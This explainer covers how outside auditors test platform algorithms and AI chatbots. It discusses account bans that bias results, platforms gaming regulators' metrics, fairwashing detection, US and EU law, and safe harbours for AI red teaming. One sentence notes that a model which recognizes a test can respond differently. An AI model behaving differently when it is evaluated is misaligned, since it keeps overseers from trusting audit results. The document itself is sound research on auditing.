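Behavior that depends on a long user history is even harder to test from outside. *Challenges of Auditing* says that independent researchers have no way to test the personalized features of health chatbots at scale, and recommends that regulators require APIs that reproduce the consumer product. It cites a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health advice to a user's religion and did not recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism. An auditor could randomly vary a detail such as religion across accounts, but each account would first need a realistic history. A long conversation or an agent's entire task counts as one observation, however many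 steps it contains, just as an account's whole feed does.

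## How can a platform distort an audit, and how can auditors respond?

An audit describes a platform accurately only if the platform treats the auditor's accounts and queries as it treats everyone else's. Defences against spam and fraud can distort an audit by accident when they remove test accounts. A company can also distort an audit by restricting researchers, or by improving the metric outsiders use to judge it without improving the service much. Auditors often can't tell from outside which of these has happened.

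### Accounts lost to bot defences

Platforms have good reasons to look for fake accounts. Reuters reported that an internal Meta analysis from 2022 found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or low-quality products (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). Meta says it routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open. An auditor's new advertiser account, opened to test the rules, can look much the same. According to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026), X requires accounts it has flagged to pass a test showing that a real person runs them.

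Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's automated moderation also deletes ordinary users' accounts by mistake, and that these users can often appeal only to more AI. A ban on an auditor's account therefore doesn't prove that the company has recognized the audit.

Attrition, the loss of test accounts, reduces only the audit's precision if it is random in both arms. The lost internet connections in the TikTok election audit, for example, have no obvious link to either party. Bans are more likely to bias the result because the platform bases them on an account's profile and behaviour, which may include the signal under study.

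In the invented audit of political posts, 20 accounts display an older age and 20 a younger one. Suppose age has no effect on the feed. In each group, ten accounts engage heavily with politics and would see 24% political posts, while the other ten would see 16%, so both groups would average 20%. The platform then bans two of the politically active accounts in the older group and eight in the younger one, perhaps because heavy political activity from a new, young account resembles a spam campaign. The 18 remaining older accounts average 19.6% and the 12 remaining younger ones 17.3%. The auditor finds a gap of 2.2 percentage points, even though age did not change what any account saw.

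The auditor should first compare how many accounts each arm has lost. If age did not affect bans, a split at least as uneven as two and eight would still occur about 6.5% of the time. A test at the 5% level would therefore miss the problem here, as it often will in small audits. It also helps to check whether accounts had unusual feeds in the days before they were banned.

The auditor can then calculate worst-case bounds on the effect by filling in the missing results. For the lower bound, they assume the banned older accounts would have seen as few political posts as possible and the banned younger ones as many as possible. For the upper bound, they assume the reverse.

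| Assumed political share for banned accounts | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | −32.8 points | +17.2 points |
| Between 10% and 30% | −3.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Between 16% and 24%, as in the remaining accounts | −0.8 points | +3.2 points |

All three ranges include zero, so the auditor can't conclude that age matters. The distance between the bounds follows a simple rule:

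width = (proportion lost in arm 1 + proportion lost in arm 0) × assumed range

With losses of 10% and 40% and an assumed range of 20 points, the bounds are 10 points wide. If each arm had lost one account, they would be 2 points wide. The narrower ranges depend on an assumption that the auditor can't check, since the platform may have banned the accounts with the strangest feeds. The bounds also leave out ordinary sampling error, so the true uncertainty is larger.

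Some auditors pair accounts across arms and drop both if either fails, as in the TikTok audit. This keeps the groups the same size but doesn't remove the bias if failure depends on what an account does or sees. It also hides uneven losses, so auditors should report the losses in each arm before matching. Uneven ban rates can also be a finding. For example, if an auditor assigns ages to accounts at random, a clear difference in ban rates between ages would show that the platform's moderation responds to age.

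A platform's defences can end a study. According to *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, TikTok increased its bot detection after 11 November 2024, and the team could not study the period after the election. Nothing indicates that TikTok was targeting the researchers.

### Research tools that companies closed

A company can also make research harder by restricting access to data. Meta bought CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in 2016 and closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Ortutay (2024) reports in *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* that dozens of organizations had asked Meta to keep it running until at least January. CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, accepts only academic and nonprofit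 researchers, which excludes most news organizations. Tens of thousands of people had access to CrowdTangle, while only several hundred researchers had reportedly received access to the new library, according to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*.

Meta said that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture of its platforms. On the CrowdTangle help page, it also said it had designed the new library to meet new legal requirements for sharing data. But CJR's *Meta is getting rid of CrowdTangle* describes a joint investigation, involving the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, that found the library less transparent and less accessible than CrowdTangle.

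Twitter ended free access to its API in February 2023. Researchers could previously collect millions of tweets a day, but now had to pay $100 a month for 10,000, according to CJR's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023). Large packages cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month. Nieman Lab calculated that the most expensive one supplied a fifth as many tweets as an earlier research feed at about 400 times the price. A survey of 167 researchers found that the change had led them to cancel or halt more than 100 projects, or move them to other platforms.

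These decisions hurt researchers, but that may not have been the aim. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) notes that platforms have also restricted access to stop competing AI companies from training on their data. Charging for data brings in money too.

Randomized audits can continue without these tools because test accounts don't need them. But auditors lose context, such as how much of each kind of content a platform hosts. The TikTok election audit could not measure this.

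### The dispute over Meta's 2020 experiments

In meetings with Pierri and colleagues, some platforms suggested that researchers state their hypotheses and let the company test them. Meta's collaboration with academics during the 2020 US election was similar, and the project's independent observer called it "independence by permission". Two lead academics selected 15 others, and Meta said it could not restrict their findings. But Meta was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

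From 24 September to 23 December 2020, an experiment replaced Facebook's algorithmic feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen users. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. But during the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the algorithmic feed to limit false claims about voter fraud, and the published study did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

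If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share was about 59. If the changes lowered the algorithmic share by 24% from 3 November, for a little over half of the experiment, and didn't affect the chronological feed, then by a rough calculation the algorithmic share would have averaged about 68 without them. The usual algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the gap would have been 32% instead of 41%.

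This is only an illustration, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while the experiment counted posts from any source with at least two reports against it. Outsiders also don't know the exact dates and effects of most of the changes.

The changes did not undo the random assignment, so the experiment still compared a chronological feed with the algorithm that Meta was running that autumn. But the result may not apply to the algorithm that Meta normally runs. The researchers had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results, but their readers had no way of knowing that the system had changed partway through the study. There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and it had an obvious reason to limit false claims about the vote. But Bagchi and colleagues point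 out that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms the way researchers register their plans in advance, so a company that wanted to look better during a study could make similar changes.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), a study from the same project led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin, has a similar limitation. For three months, the researchers gave half of nearly 16,000 volunteers feeds without posts by sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. This did not detectably change any of the ten outcomes measured on each platform, including belief in false claims. But Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) argues in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that the control group was not using ordinary Facebook, because Meta had already cleaned up its feeds. The experiment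 removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day. The study is good evidence that removing a few more posts for three months changes little, but weak evidence about what would happen if Meta stopped moderating misinformation.

A public, dated log of major algorithm changes would prevent much of this confusion. Without one, auditors can run an unchanged set of test accounts before, during and after an experiment. A sudden shift in those accounts' feeds would suggest that the algorithm had changed, although news events could also cause such a shift.

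### Cleaning up what regulators search for

A company that knows how outsiders judge it can focus on doing well on that test. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its ads, to look for scams. According to documents that Reuters reviewed, Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the apparent scams. Within a few months, they found fewer than 100 such ads in one week, and none on the last four days of that week. Meta later built keyword lists for other countries, based on what regulators there might search for.

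Meta replied that this was not misleading, because it removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point, and the removals helped people in Japan, but they also meant that the searches were no longer a reliable guide to the ads that remained. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' keywords find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 would reduce the regulators' count to zero but remove only 5% of the scam ads.

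An auditor could test for this by drawing up a long list of search terms, randomly choosing half to publish, and keeping the rest secret. If scams later fell much more under the published terms than under the secret ones, the company would probably be working to improve the test result. If scams fell equally under both sets, it would probably have reduced them more generally. The auditor would have to replace the secret terms regularly, because the company can record what people search for.

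### Scoring every version of the same post

A platform can also improve its score without removing anything. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) consider a regulator that uses software to score posts from 0 (apparently harmless) to 1 (clearly harmful). The platform's score M is the average score of everything it recommends, and the regulator allows at most 0.20. The quantity that matters is harmful exposure H, the proportion of recommendations that are actually harmful.

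Such software often reacts to wording. In their example, a harmful post scores 0.85 as originally written and 0.10 after rewording, though it is equally harmful either way. A platform that recommended only the reworded version would score 0.10 overall and pass, even though every recommendation was harmful. Changing the caption, thumbnail or translation could give it the same advantage.

Burnat and Davidson's repair groups all versions with the same meaning into a class and gives each version the highest score of any version in that class. Rewording then makes no difference. For each harmful class, the auditor notes this highest score, and the lowest of these across the harmful classes is called the coverage, α. In the example, α is 0.85. Every harmful recommendation now contributes at least 0.85 to the total, so M is at least 0.85 × H. This gives a cap on harmful exposure:

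H ≤ M / α ≤ 0.20 / 0.85 ≈ 0.235

A platform that passes can therefore make at most about 23.5% of its recommendations harmful. Without the repair, the auditor can rely only on the lowest score of any harmful version, which is 0.10. The cap would then be 0.20 / 0.10, or 200% of recommendations, which is no limit at all. Giving each version its class's average score would also prevent the platform from benefiting from rewording, but would raise the cap to 42.1%.

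Burnat and Davidson also simulated a platform that maximizes engagement while staying within the limit. All of its recommendations were harmful under the original metric, compared with 7.4% under the repaired one. Across 500 randomly generated sets of posts, the averages were 100% and 11.6%. They invented all the scores and engagement values and did not test the method on a deployed platform. The cap follows from the mathematics, but only if its assumptions hold.

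One assumption is that the auditor has grouped and labelled the posts correctly. If not, the cap becomes:

H ≤ M / α + η

Here η is the largest proportion of recommendations that could be mislabelled. The auditor needs this maximum rather than an average error rate, because a platform could recommend mostly the harmful posts that the auditor had labelled harmless. Coverage can also fail. If the software assigns at most 0.05 to every version of some harmful post, the cap rises to 4.0 and is again uninformative. The auditor would have to report that class separately or improve the software. The method also doesn't cover new kinds of rewording that the auditor left out of the published rules.

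### Comparing official data with what users see

If a platform gives auditors a special interface, it could return fairer answers there than it gives to users. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who sees only that interface can't detect this, however many queries they send, as long as the altered answers meet the fairness standard. To detect it, the auditor needs a second source that the platform doesn't control, such as the public website.

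The two sources rarely match perfectly, even on an honest platform. In the researchers' simulation, the official interface recorded gender but the public one showed only first names, so they guessed gender from the names and were right 94.2% of the time. Among 127 cases checked in both places, wrong guesses would produce about seven mismatches on average, and would produce more than 12 less than 5% of the time. A count above 12 would therefore suggest that the platform was changing its official answers. By checking 127 cases out of a total of 750 queries, the auditor had a 70% chance of detecting a platform that altered about a third of the unfavourable answers for women.

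The auditor must estimate the normal mismatch rate independently, because a dishonest platform could claim a rate high enough to hide its changes. Mismatches can also have innocent causes. *Should we trust web-scraped data?* (2023) compared answers scraped from a question-and-answer site with the operator's own database. The scraped answers were longer and better rated, perhaps because moderators or authors had quickly deleted the poor ones. Similarly, researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's research API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections. These showed that the API was unreliable, but not that TikTok had altered it on purpose.

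The second source also has to be trustworthy. If a platform recognizes the auditor's accounts, it can show them the same improved results as the official interface, and the two sources will agree. *Auditing Recommender Systems* suggests also comparing against crowdsourced data, which would help because the data come from real users.

### Surprise and private knowledge

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit. A platform could use the notice to install a more lenient model and remove it afterwards. Unannounced tests make this harder, and repeated tests at random times make it more expensive, because the platform would have to keep the lenient model running. Publishing a detailed plan in advance would alert the platform, so an auditor can register the plan under embargo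 and release it with the results. The test also has to resemble ordinary use, since a platform or model that recognizes it can respond differently.

An auditor who already knows the right answers can also use them to detect manipulation. Suppose an auditor has job applications that experts have already judged. If the platform changes some decisions to make its acceptance rates look equal, its answers will probably disagree with the experts' more often. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this method fails if the platform knows what the auditor will compare its answers with, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. The auditor therefore has to keep the experts' judgements private.

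Even private knowledge can fail to expose manipulation, because honest models make mistakes too. For example, a platform might receive 1,000 applications, half from each of two groups, and accept 60% of one group and 50% of the other. It can hide the gap by changing 50 of the second group's rejections to acceptances. If 35 of these changes contradict the experts and 15 correct earlier mistakes, the platform's error rate rises by two percentage points. An auditor who has to tolerate differences of that size between honest models won't detect the manipulation.

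In experiments with census records and celebrity photographs, platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points between groups. Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 5,000 solved the problem for an easy task, recognizing whether someone was smiling. On the other tasks, some unfairness remained undetectable because honest models varied too much in accuracy. These figures are for the auditor's worst case, in which the platform can identify every audit query and sees them all before answering.

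Auditors might learn more if a platform declared in advance what type of model it uses, because that would limit the answers it could plausibly give. But Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues note in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that earlier researchers had demonstrated this approach only with simple linear models on small datasets. They consider it an open question whether a practical version is possible.

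## What legal risks do auditors face in the United States?

A company that finds an auditor's test accounts can ban them and take legal action. Large platforms' terms of service, the contract users accept at sign-up, generally forbid false identities and automated data collection, and many audits need both. This is why Sandvig and colleagues expected in 2014 that American computer-crime law would make test accounts unworkable. In June 2016, Sandvig, three other professors and the publisher of the news site The Intercept sued the US government over that law.

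### When breaking the terms might be a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking statute from the 1980s, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if, for example, the offender acted for profit. The Act doesn't define authorization. If a website's terms determine who is authorized, an auditor who signs up under a false name may be committing a crime.

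Two of the professors, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to test hiring websites for race and gender discrimination. They would create fictitious job seekers and jobs, label the jobs as not real, and compare how the sites ranked the candidates. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), a federal district court in Washington held that most of the professors' plans were legal under the Act. It reasoned that scraping a public page, or visiting it with a bot, was only a way of using information that anyone could see. But the court held that creating fictitious accounts would violate the Act, because an account gives access to information that other visitors can't see. It let Wilson and Mislove continue with one claim, that applying the Act to their research would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

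Two years later, in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the same judge read the Act more narrowly. He ruled that people access a website without authorization only if they bypass an "authentication gate", such as a password requirement that checks whether they are the person with access rights. Opening an account that anyone can open does not bypass a gate, even if the details are invented. The judge reasoned that terms of service are long, changeable and seldom read, so they don't give people fair warning of what is criminal, and that enforcing them as criminal law would let each website decide what is a crime. Since the planned research was not a crime, he dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research.

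Researchers sometimes read more into these rulings than they contain. The 2018 decision held that fake accounts would violate the Act. The 2020 decision held that they would not, but it gave nobody permission to break a contract, and the judge noted that doing so may have consequences in civil law. Morosini and colleagues nevertheless write in their audit of X that a 2018 decision allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms for research purposes, although they also had a law clinic check their approach. In ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*, the professors' lawyers describe the 2020 result as a victory but also as one judge's opinion, with no order preventing a prosecution. The professors appealed for that reason, and dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court interpreted the Act in another case.

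### Public pages and closed gates

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant who took money to look up a license plate in a police database, though department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse access they already have.

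Kerr (2021), a law professor whose work the Court cited, concludes in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* that breaking terms of service is not a crime under the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) is more cautious because the Court, in a footnote, declined to say whether contracts and policies can make information off limits or only technical barriers can. A rule against using a site for research probably would not make its information off limits, since it limits the purpose of access. It is less clear whether a rule that excludes some people from the site altogether would do so.

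The other leading case, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, was brought by a company rather than an auditor. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which employees might leave. LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter in 2017, and hiQ sued. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ during the lawsuit. The court reasoned that nobody needs authorization to view a page that anyone can open. The ruling was preliminary, so hiQ only had to raise a serious question about the Act's meaning.

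The ruling is more useful to someone auditing public search results than to someone auditing a personalized feed that requires a login. The Ninth Circuit distinguished hiQ from Power Ventures, a company it had held liable under the Act in 2016. Power Ventures collected data from password-protected Facebook profiles and continued after Facebook told it to stop, getting around Facebook's blocks.

| What an auditor might do | How courts have treated it under the CFAA |
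|---|---|
| Scrape pages that anyone can open | Probably legal, according to the Ninth Circuit's preliminary ruling |
| Open a test account with invented details on a site that anyone can join | Not a crime, according to the 2020 *Sandvig* decision, which other courts don't have to follow |
| Use false or borrowed business documents to pass an identity check | Left open in *Sandvig* |
| Continue to use password-protected pages after a cease-and-desist letter | Power Ventures was liable for this, though it also evaded technical blocks |
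| Log in with someone else's password after losing one's own access | A violation, in a case about a former employee |

The outcome of the LinkedIn case is less encouraging for auditors. The National Law Review's *LinkedIn's Data Scraping Battle with hiQ Labs Ends with Proposed Judgment* reports that in November 2022 the trial court held LinkedIn's bans on scraping and fake profiles enforceable as a contract. The companies settled a month later, and in their *Stipulation and Proposed Consent Judgment* (2022), hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn, whether logged in or not. It also agreed that LinkedIn could establish liability under the CFAA, partly because hiQ had used fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) notes that these concessions set no precedent, because hiQ agreed to them and the court did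 not rule on them.

### What prosecutors have promised

In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. An auditor who checks whether a job site ranks women lower is not looking for a security flaw, so the policy probably doesn't cover most of the audits described so far.

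Auditors benefit more from the department's statement that it would not prosecute most cases in which someone only exceeds the access that a contract allows, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022). But a later administration can change the policy without Congress. The policy also doesn't affect civil claims under the Act, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, so companies can still sue. To win, a company has to show a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. Since *Van Buren*, that loss has to come from technological harm, such as corrupted files, which a few test accounts are unlikely to cause.

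### Contract and copyright

Contract law is a more likely basis for a lawsuit against an auditor, because a fake account usually breaches the platform's terms of service. But the platform normally has to show that the breach caused it a loss. Forty accounts that scroll through a feed cost it almost nothing, and the harm to its reputation comes from what the auditor publishes rather than from the breach.

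A company can partly avoid this difficulty by fixing the damages in advance. The terms X introduced in November 2024 set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views within 24 hours in violation of those terms. Morosini and colleagues' accounts viewed about 200,000 posts in 24 days, far below that threshold, but a large scraping study could exceed it. A company can also ask for an injunction, like the one that required hiQ to delete its LinkedIn data and the software it had built to collect and analyse them. A similar order could force an auditor to destroy the evidence behind a published finding.

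An auditor's legal risk can also depend on whether they are logged in. In January 2024, a federal court in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit the data company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. The terms governed people's use of their accounts, and Bright Data was not using one.

Copyright law creates a separate risk, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Google sued SerpApi, which sells scraped search results, under this rule in December 2025 for getting around Google's defences against bots. An auditor who bypasses similar defences to record search results could face the same claim, even if each query is otherwise harmless. The law exempts good-faith security research, but again the researcher has to be looking for security flaws.

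### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

A platform can stop a study without going to court. For the Ad Observatory, a New York University project on political advertising, volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them and the reasons Facebook gave for showing them. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook demanded that the researchers end the collection. In August 2021, it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its ad library interface and to CrowdTangle. Facebook never sued them, so no court has ruled on whether it was entitled to do this.

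Facebook said that the extension collected data about people who had not installed it, and that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) privacy order required Facebook to act. The first claim depends on whether advertisers count as users whose privacy deserves protection. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. The second claim was wrong. An FTC official wrote to Facebook that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

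The order does explain some of Facebook's caution. It followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's personality quiz collected data from the people who took it and from their Facebook friends, and the data went to a political consultancy. The scandal affected up to 87 million people, most of whom had never seen the quiz. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. Facebook therefore has good reason to ask what a researcher's software collects and who will receive the data.

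### X and its critics

In July 2023, X sued the group behind the TikTok tests, then called the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The group had scraped posts for research that criticized X's handling of hate speech and disinformation. X accused it of trying to scare off advertisers and claimed tens of millions of dollars in lost revenue. The court dismissed the case on 25 March 2024. The judge concluded that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X appealed.

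The ruling gives auditors only limited protection. X's contract claim failed largely because the losses came from advertisers' reactions to published research, not from the scraping. A company that asked only for the cost of extra server traffic, or for an order against further scraping, would have a more conventional claim. The Knight First Amendment Institute and other civil liberties groups made a similarly limited argument to the court. According to the Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, they argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism or to recover money for damage to their reputation.

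X also sued the watchdog group Media Matters, which had reported in November 2023 that X showed major brands' ads next to pro-Nazi posts. X alleged that Media Matters had produced these pairings by using a test account that followed only extremist accounts and large advertisers, and by repeatedly refreshing the feed. X's claim for damages thus raised the objection that test accounts are unrealistic. An auditor can prepare for this objection by publishing how the test accounts behaved and stating that the result shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often.

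Even a defendant with a strong case may not be able to afford the legal fees. Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars fighting X, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). By comparison, Ali and colleagues spent about $8,500 on the ads for their study of Facebook. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit overturned an order that had blocked X's related suits in Ireland and Singapore, because Media Matters had waited too long to request the order.

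The threat of such a case alone can discourage research. Pierri and colleagues report that some platform representatives alluded, in meetings with them, to possible legal action against researchers and nonprofits. They contrast the companies' large legal departments with the small, fragmented ones at universities. An auditor can reduce the risk by agreeing before the study on who would pay for a defence and by getting legal advice on each platform's terms.

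### What the platforms are protecting

Companies have reasons for their terms of service apart from avoiding criticism. If a platform exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, spammers would make the same claim. Scraping profiles can also compromise people's privacy. LinkedIn told the Ninth Circuit that more than 50 million members had chosen not to announce changes to their profiles. An employer who learns from hiQ that someone may be about to leave could withhold a promotion or dismiss them.

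The court gave this argument only a little weight. LinkedIn itself sold recruiters a tool that alerted them when members changed their profiles, except for members who had opted out of announcements. LinkedIn also objected to other companies profiting from data it had spent money to gather. The court replied that members own their profiles and that LinkedIn could make the profiles private. That answer is less satisfying now that AI companies want to copy entire platforms for training data.

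These concerns apply to some audits more than others. Test accounts reveal nothing private about the auditor's subjects if the auditor records only public posts and publishes only averages. Audits that use a browser extension or collect many profiles need stronger safeguards. Requiring researchers to limit what they collect, store it securely and sell none of it would address most of the privacy and copying problems without banning audits. Distinguishing researchers from spammers would still require some kind of registration or a way to appeal bans.

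### Visas

Since 2025, foreign researchers have also had to consider their immigration status. That May, the State Department announced visa restrictions for foreigners it considers responsible for censoring Americans. In December it applied the policy to five Europeans, including a former EU commissioner and leaders of groups that study or campaign against online hate and disinformation. It accused them of pressing American platforms to suppress opinions they opposed.

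One of the five, Imran Ahmed, ran the Center for Countering Digital Hate and was a permanent resident of the United States. Ahmed sued, and a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him while the court considered the case. The government says it is targeting pressure to remove speech, and running an audit doesn't amount to such pressure. But the same organization may measure what a platform recommends and then campaign for it to remove some of that content, and a foreign researcher can't be sure officials will distinguish between the two. Unlike a contract claim, this risk doesn't depend on how the auditor collected the data.

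### Safe harbours for testing AI models

Chatbot audits have the same conflict with terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users from extracting answers automatically or bypassing protective measures. Auditors can legally automate queries through the API, but its answers may differ from those consumers see in the app. A safety test may also have to include requests that the company's rules prohibit, such as questions about self-harm from a simulated teenager, and the company may suspend the account that sends them.

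In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed protections for researchers who test AI models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. AI companies would promise not to sue these researchers (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts for such research (a technical safe harbour). To keep malicious users from exploiting the technical safe harbour, companies could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers. Companies would also have to explain suspensions and offer an appeal.

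An audit needs the company to promise both not to sue the researcher and not to suspend the researcher's accounts. A researcher who is safe from lawsuits can still lose every account halfway through an experiment, and the resulting attrition may bias the results. Both promises are voluntary and bind only the company that makes them, not prosecutors or the owners of other websites that an AI agent visits during a test.

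The follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), focused more on what happens after a researcher finds a problem. Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept a wide range of reports and protect the people who send them, and a shared centre that passes reports to other developers whose models may have the same flaw. The form would need to be adapted somewhat for randomized audits. A developer can reproduce a dangerous answer from a single prompt, but to check a two-point gap between groups it needs the full experimental design, including how prompts were assigned and the analysis plan.

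Several leading developers promise not to sue people who report conventional security flaws, and some have invited outsiders to attack their models' safeguards. Anthropic started such a programme in 2024, and OpenAI ran one in 2025 that paid up to $25,000 for a prompt that defeated its biological safeguards. These programmes permit only specific tests, so they usually would not protect someone who wants to measure whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to one group of users.

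No federal statute gives auditors a general safe harbour. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, first proposed in 2021, would have protected some research on social media, but Congress did not pass it. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a new exemption from Section 1201 for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the decision, followed its advice. The Office recognized the research's value but found that the main obstacles were account suspensions and terms of service, which a copyright exemption could not remove.

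## What access does European law give auditors?

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to obtain data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million EU users, whereas auditors in the United States mostly depend on courts to read old statutes narrowly. Article 40 does not give researchers a right to open test accounts or run experiments, so it is more useful for recording and interpreting the results of a randomized audit than for running the experiment.

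### Two ways to request data

Under Article 40(12), researchers ask a platform to let them collect, automatically and in bulk, data that is already publicly accessible in its interface, such as public posts. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator asks the platform for non-public data on a researcher's behalf. The table draws mainly on the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

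| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Available since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| Who can apply | Researchers with or without an affiliation, including those at nonprofits | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Permitted purpose | Understanding systemic risks in the EU | The same, or assessing how well platforms reduce those risks |
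| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the regulator's decision, which it can extend |
| Publication | No specific duty | Researchers must make their results available free of charge |

Both routes require researchers to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request no more than they need.

The DSA's broad list of systemic risks includes the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public security, public health, minors and people's well-being. It also includes harm to fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination and freedom of expression. Audits of job ads, election feeds and teenagers' accounts would all fall within this list. Article 40 would not cover a check on whether a small reseller has swapped one language model for another, if only because the reseller has too few users.

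*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, which sets the procedure for access to non-public data, gives examples of what researchers can request. Records of what individual users saw and did would show how common each kind of behaviour is, so auditors could weight their test accounts to match real users. Changelogs for moderation systems could reveal changes like the ones Meta made during its 2020 election experiment. Researchers can also request the results of A/B tests, the randomized experiments platforms run on their own users.

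However, these examples appear in the regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no obligations. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that neither the DSA nor the regulation defines "data", and argues that platforms exploit this gap by narrowing the term to aggregated, anonymized and predefined datasets. An auditor who wants to know what 14-year-olds saw would learn little from an average over all users.

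Researchers also have to know what to ask for, and they can hardly request the results of an A/B test they don't know about. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but the catalogues don't have to be complete. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, in which the existing catalogues came across as underdeveloped and superficial.

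### Why data access does not cover experiments

Article 40 concerns data, so it can help auditors record what a platform shows, but not open the accounts or vary their ages.

| What an auditor might want | Position under Article 40 |
|---|---|
| Scrape public posts | The Commission's view is that a platform's terms may not forbid this to eligible researchers |
| Record the personalized feed of a test account | Unclear |
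| Open an account with an invented identity | No right to do so, so the platform's terms and national law still apply |
| See the results of an experiment the platform has already run | Possible under 40(4), if the regulator approves the request |
| Make the platform run a new experiment | No right, because the data do not exist yet |

The second row is unclear because each post in a feed may be public, but the selection and order exist only for one account. Bruns notes that platforms still dispute where public data ends.

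Other parts of the DSA may be more useful for experiments. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), very large platforms must offer at least one recommender option not based on profiling, which auditors can use as a baseline. They could compare it with the personalized feed on the same account, as Morosini and colleagues did with X's two feeds, or pay real users to switch, as Gauthier and colleagues did. The baseline may not be neutral, since a feed without profiling may still favour whatever is most popular. Very large platforms must also publish an archive of their advertisements.

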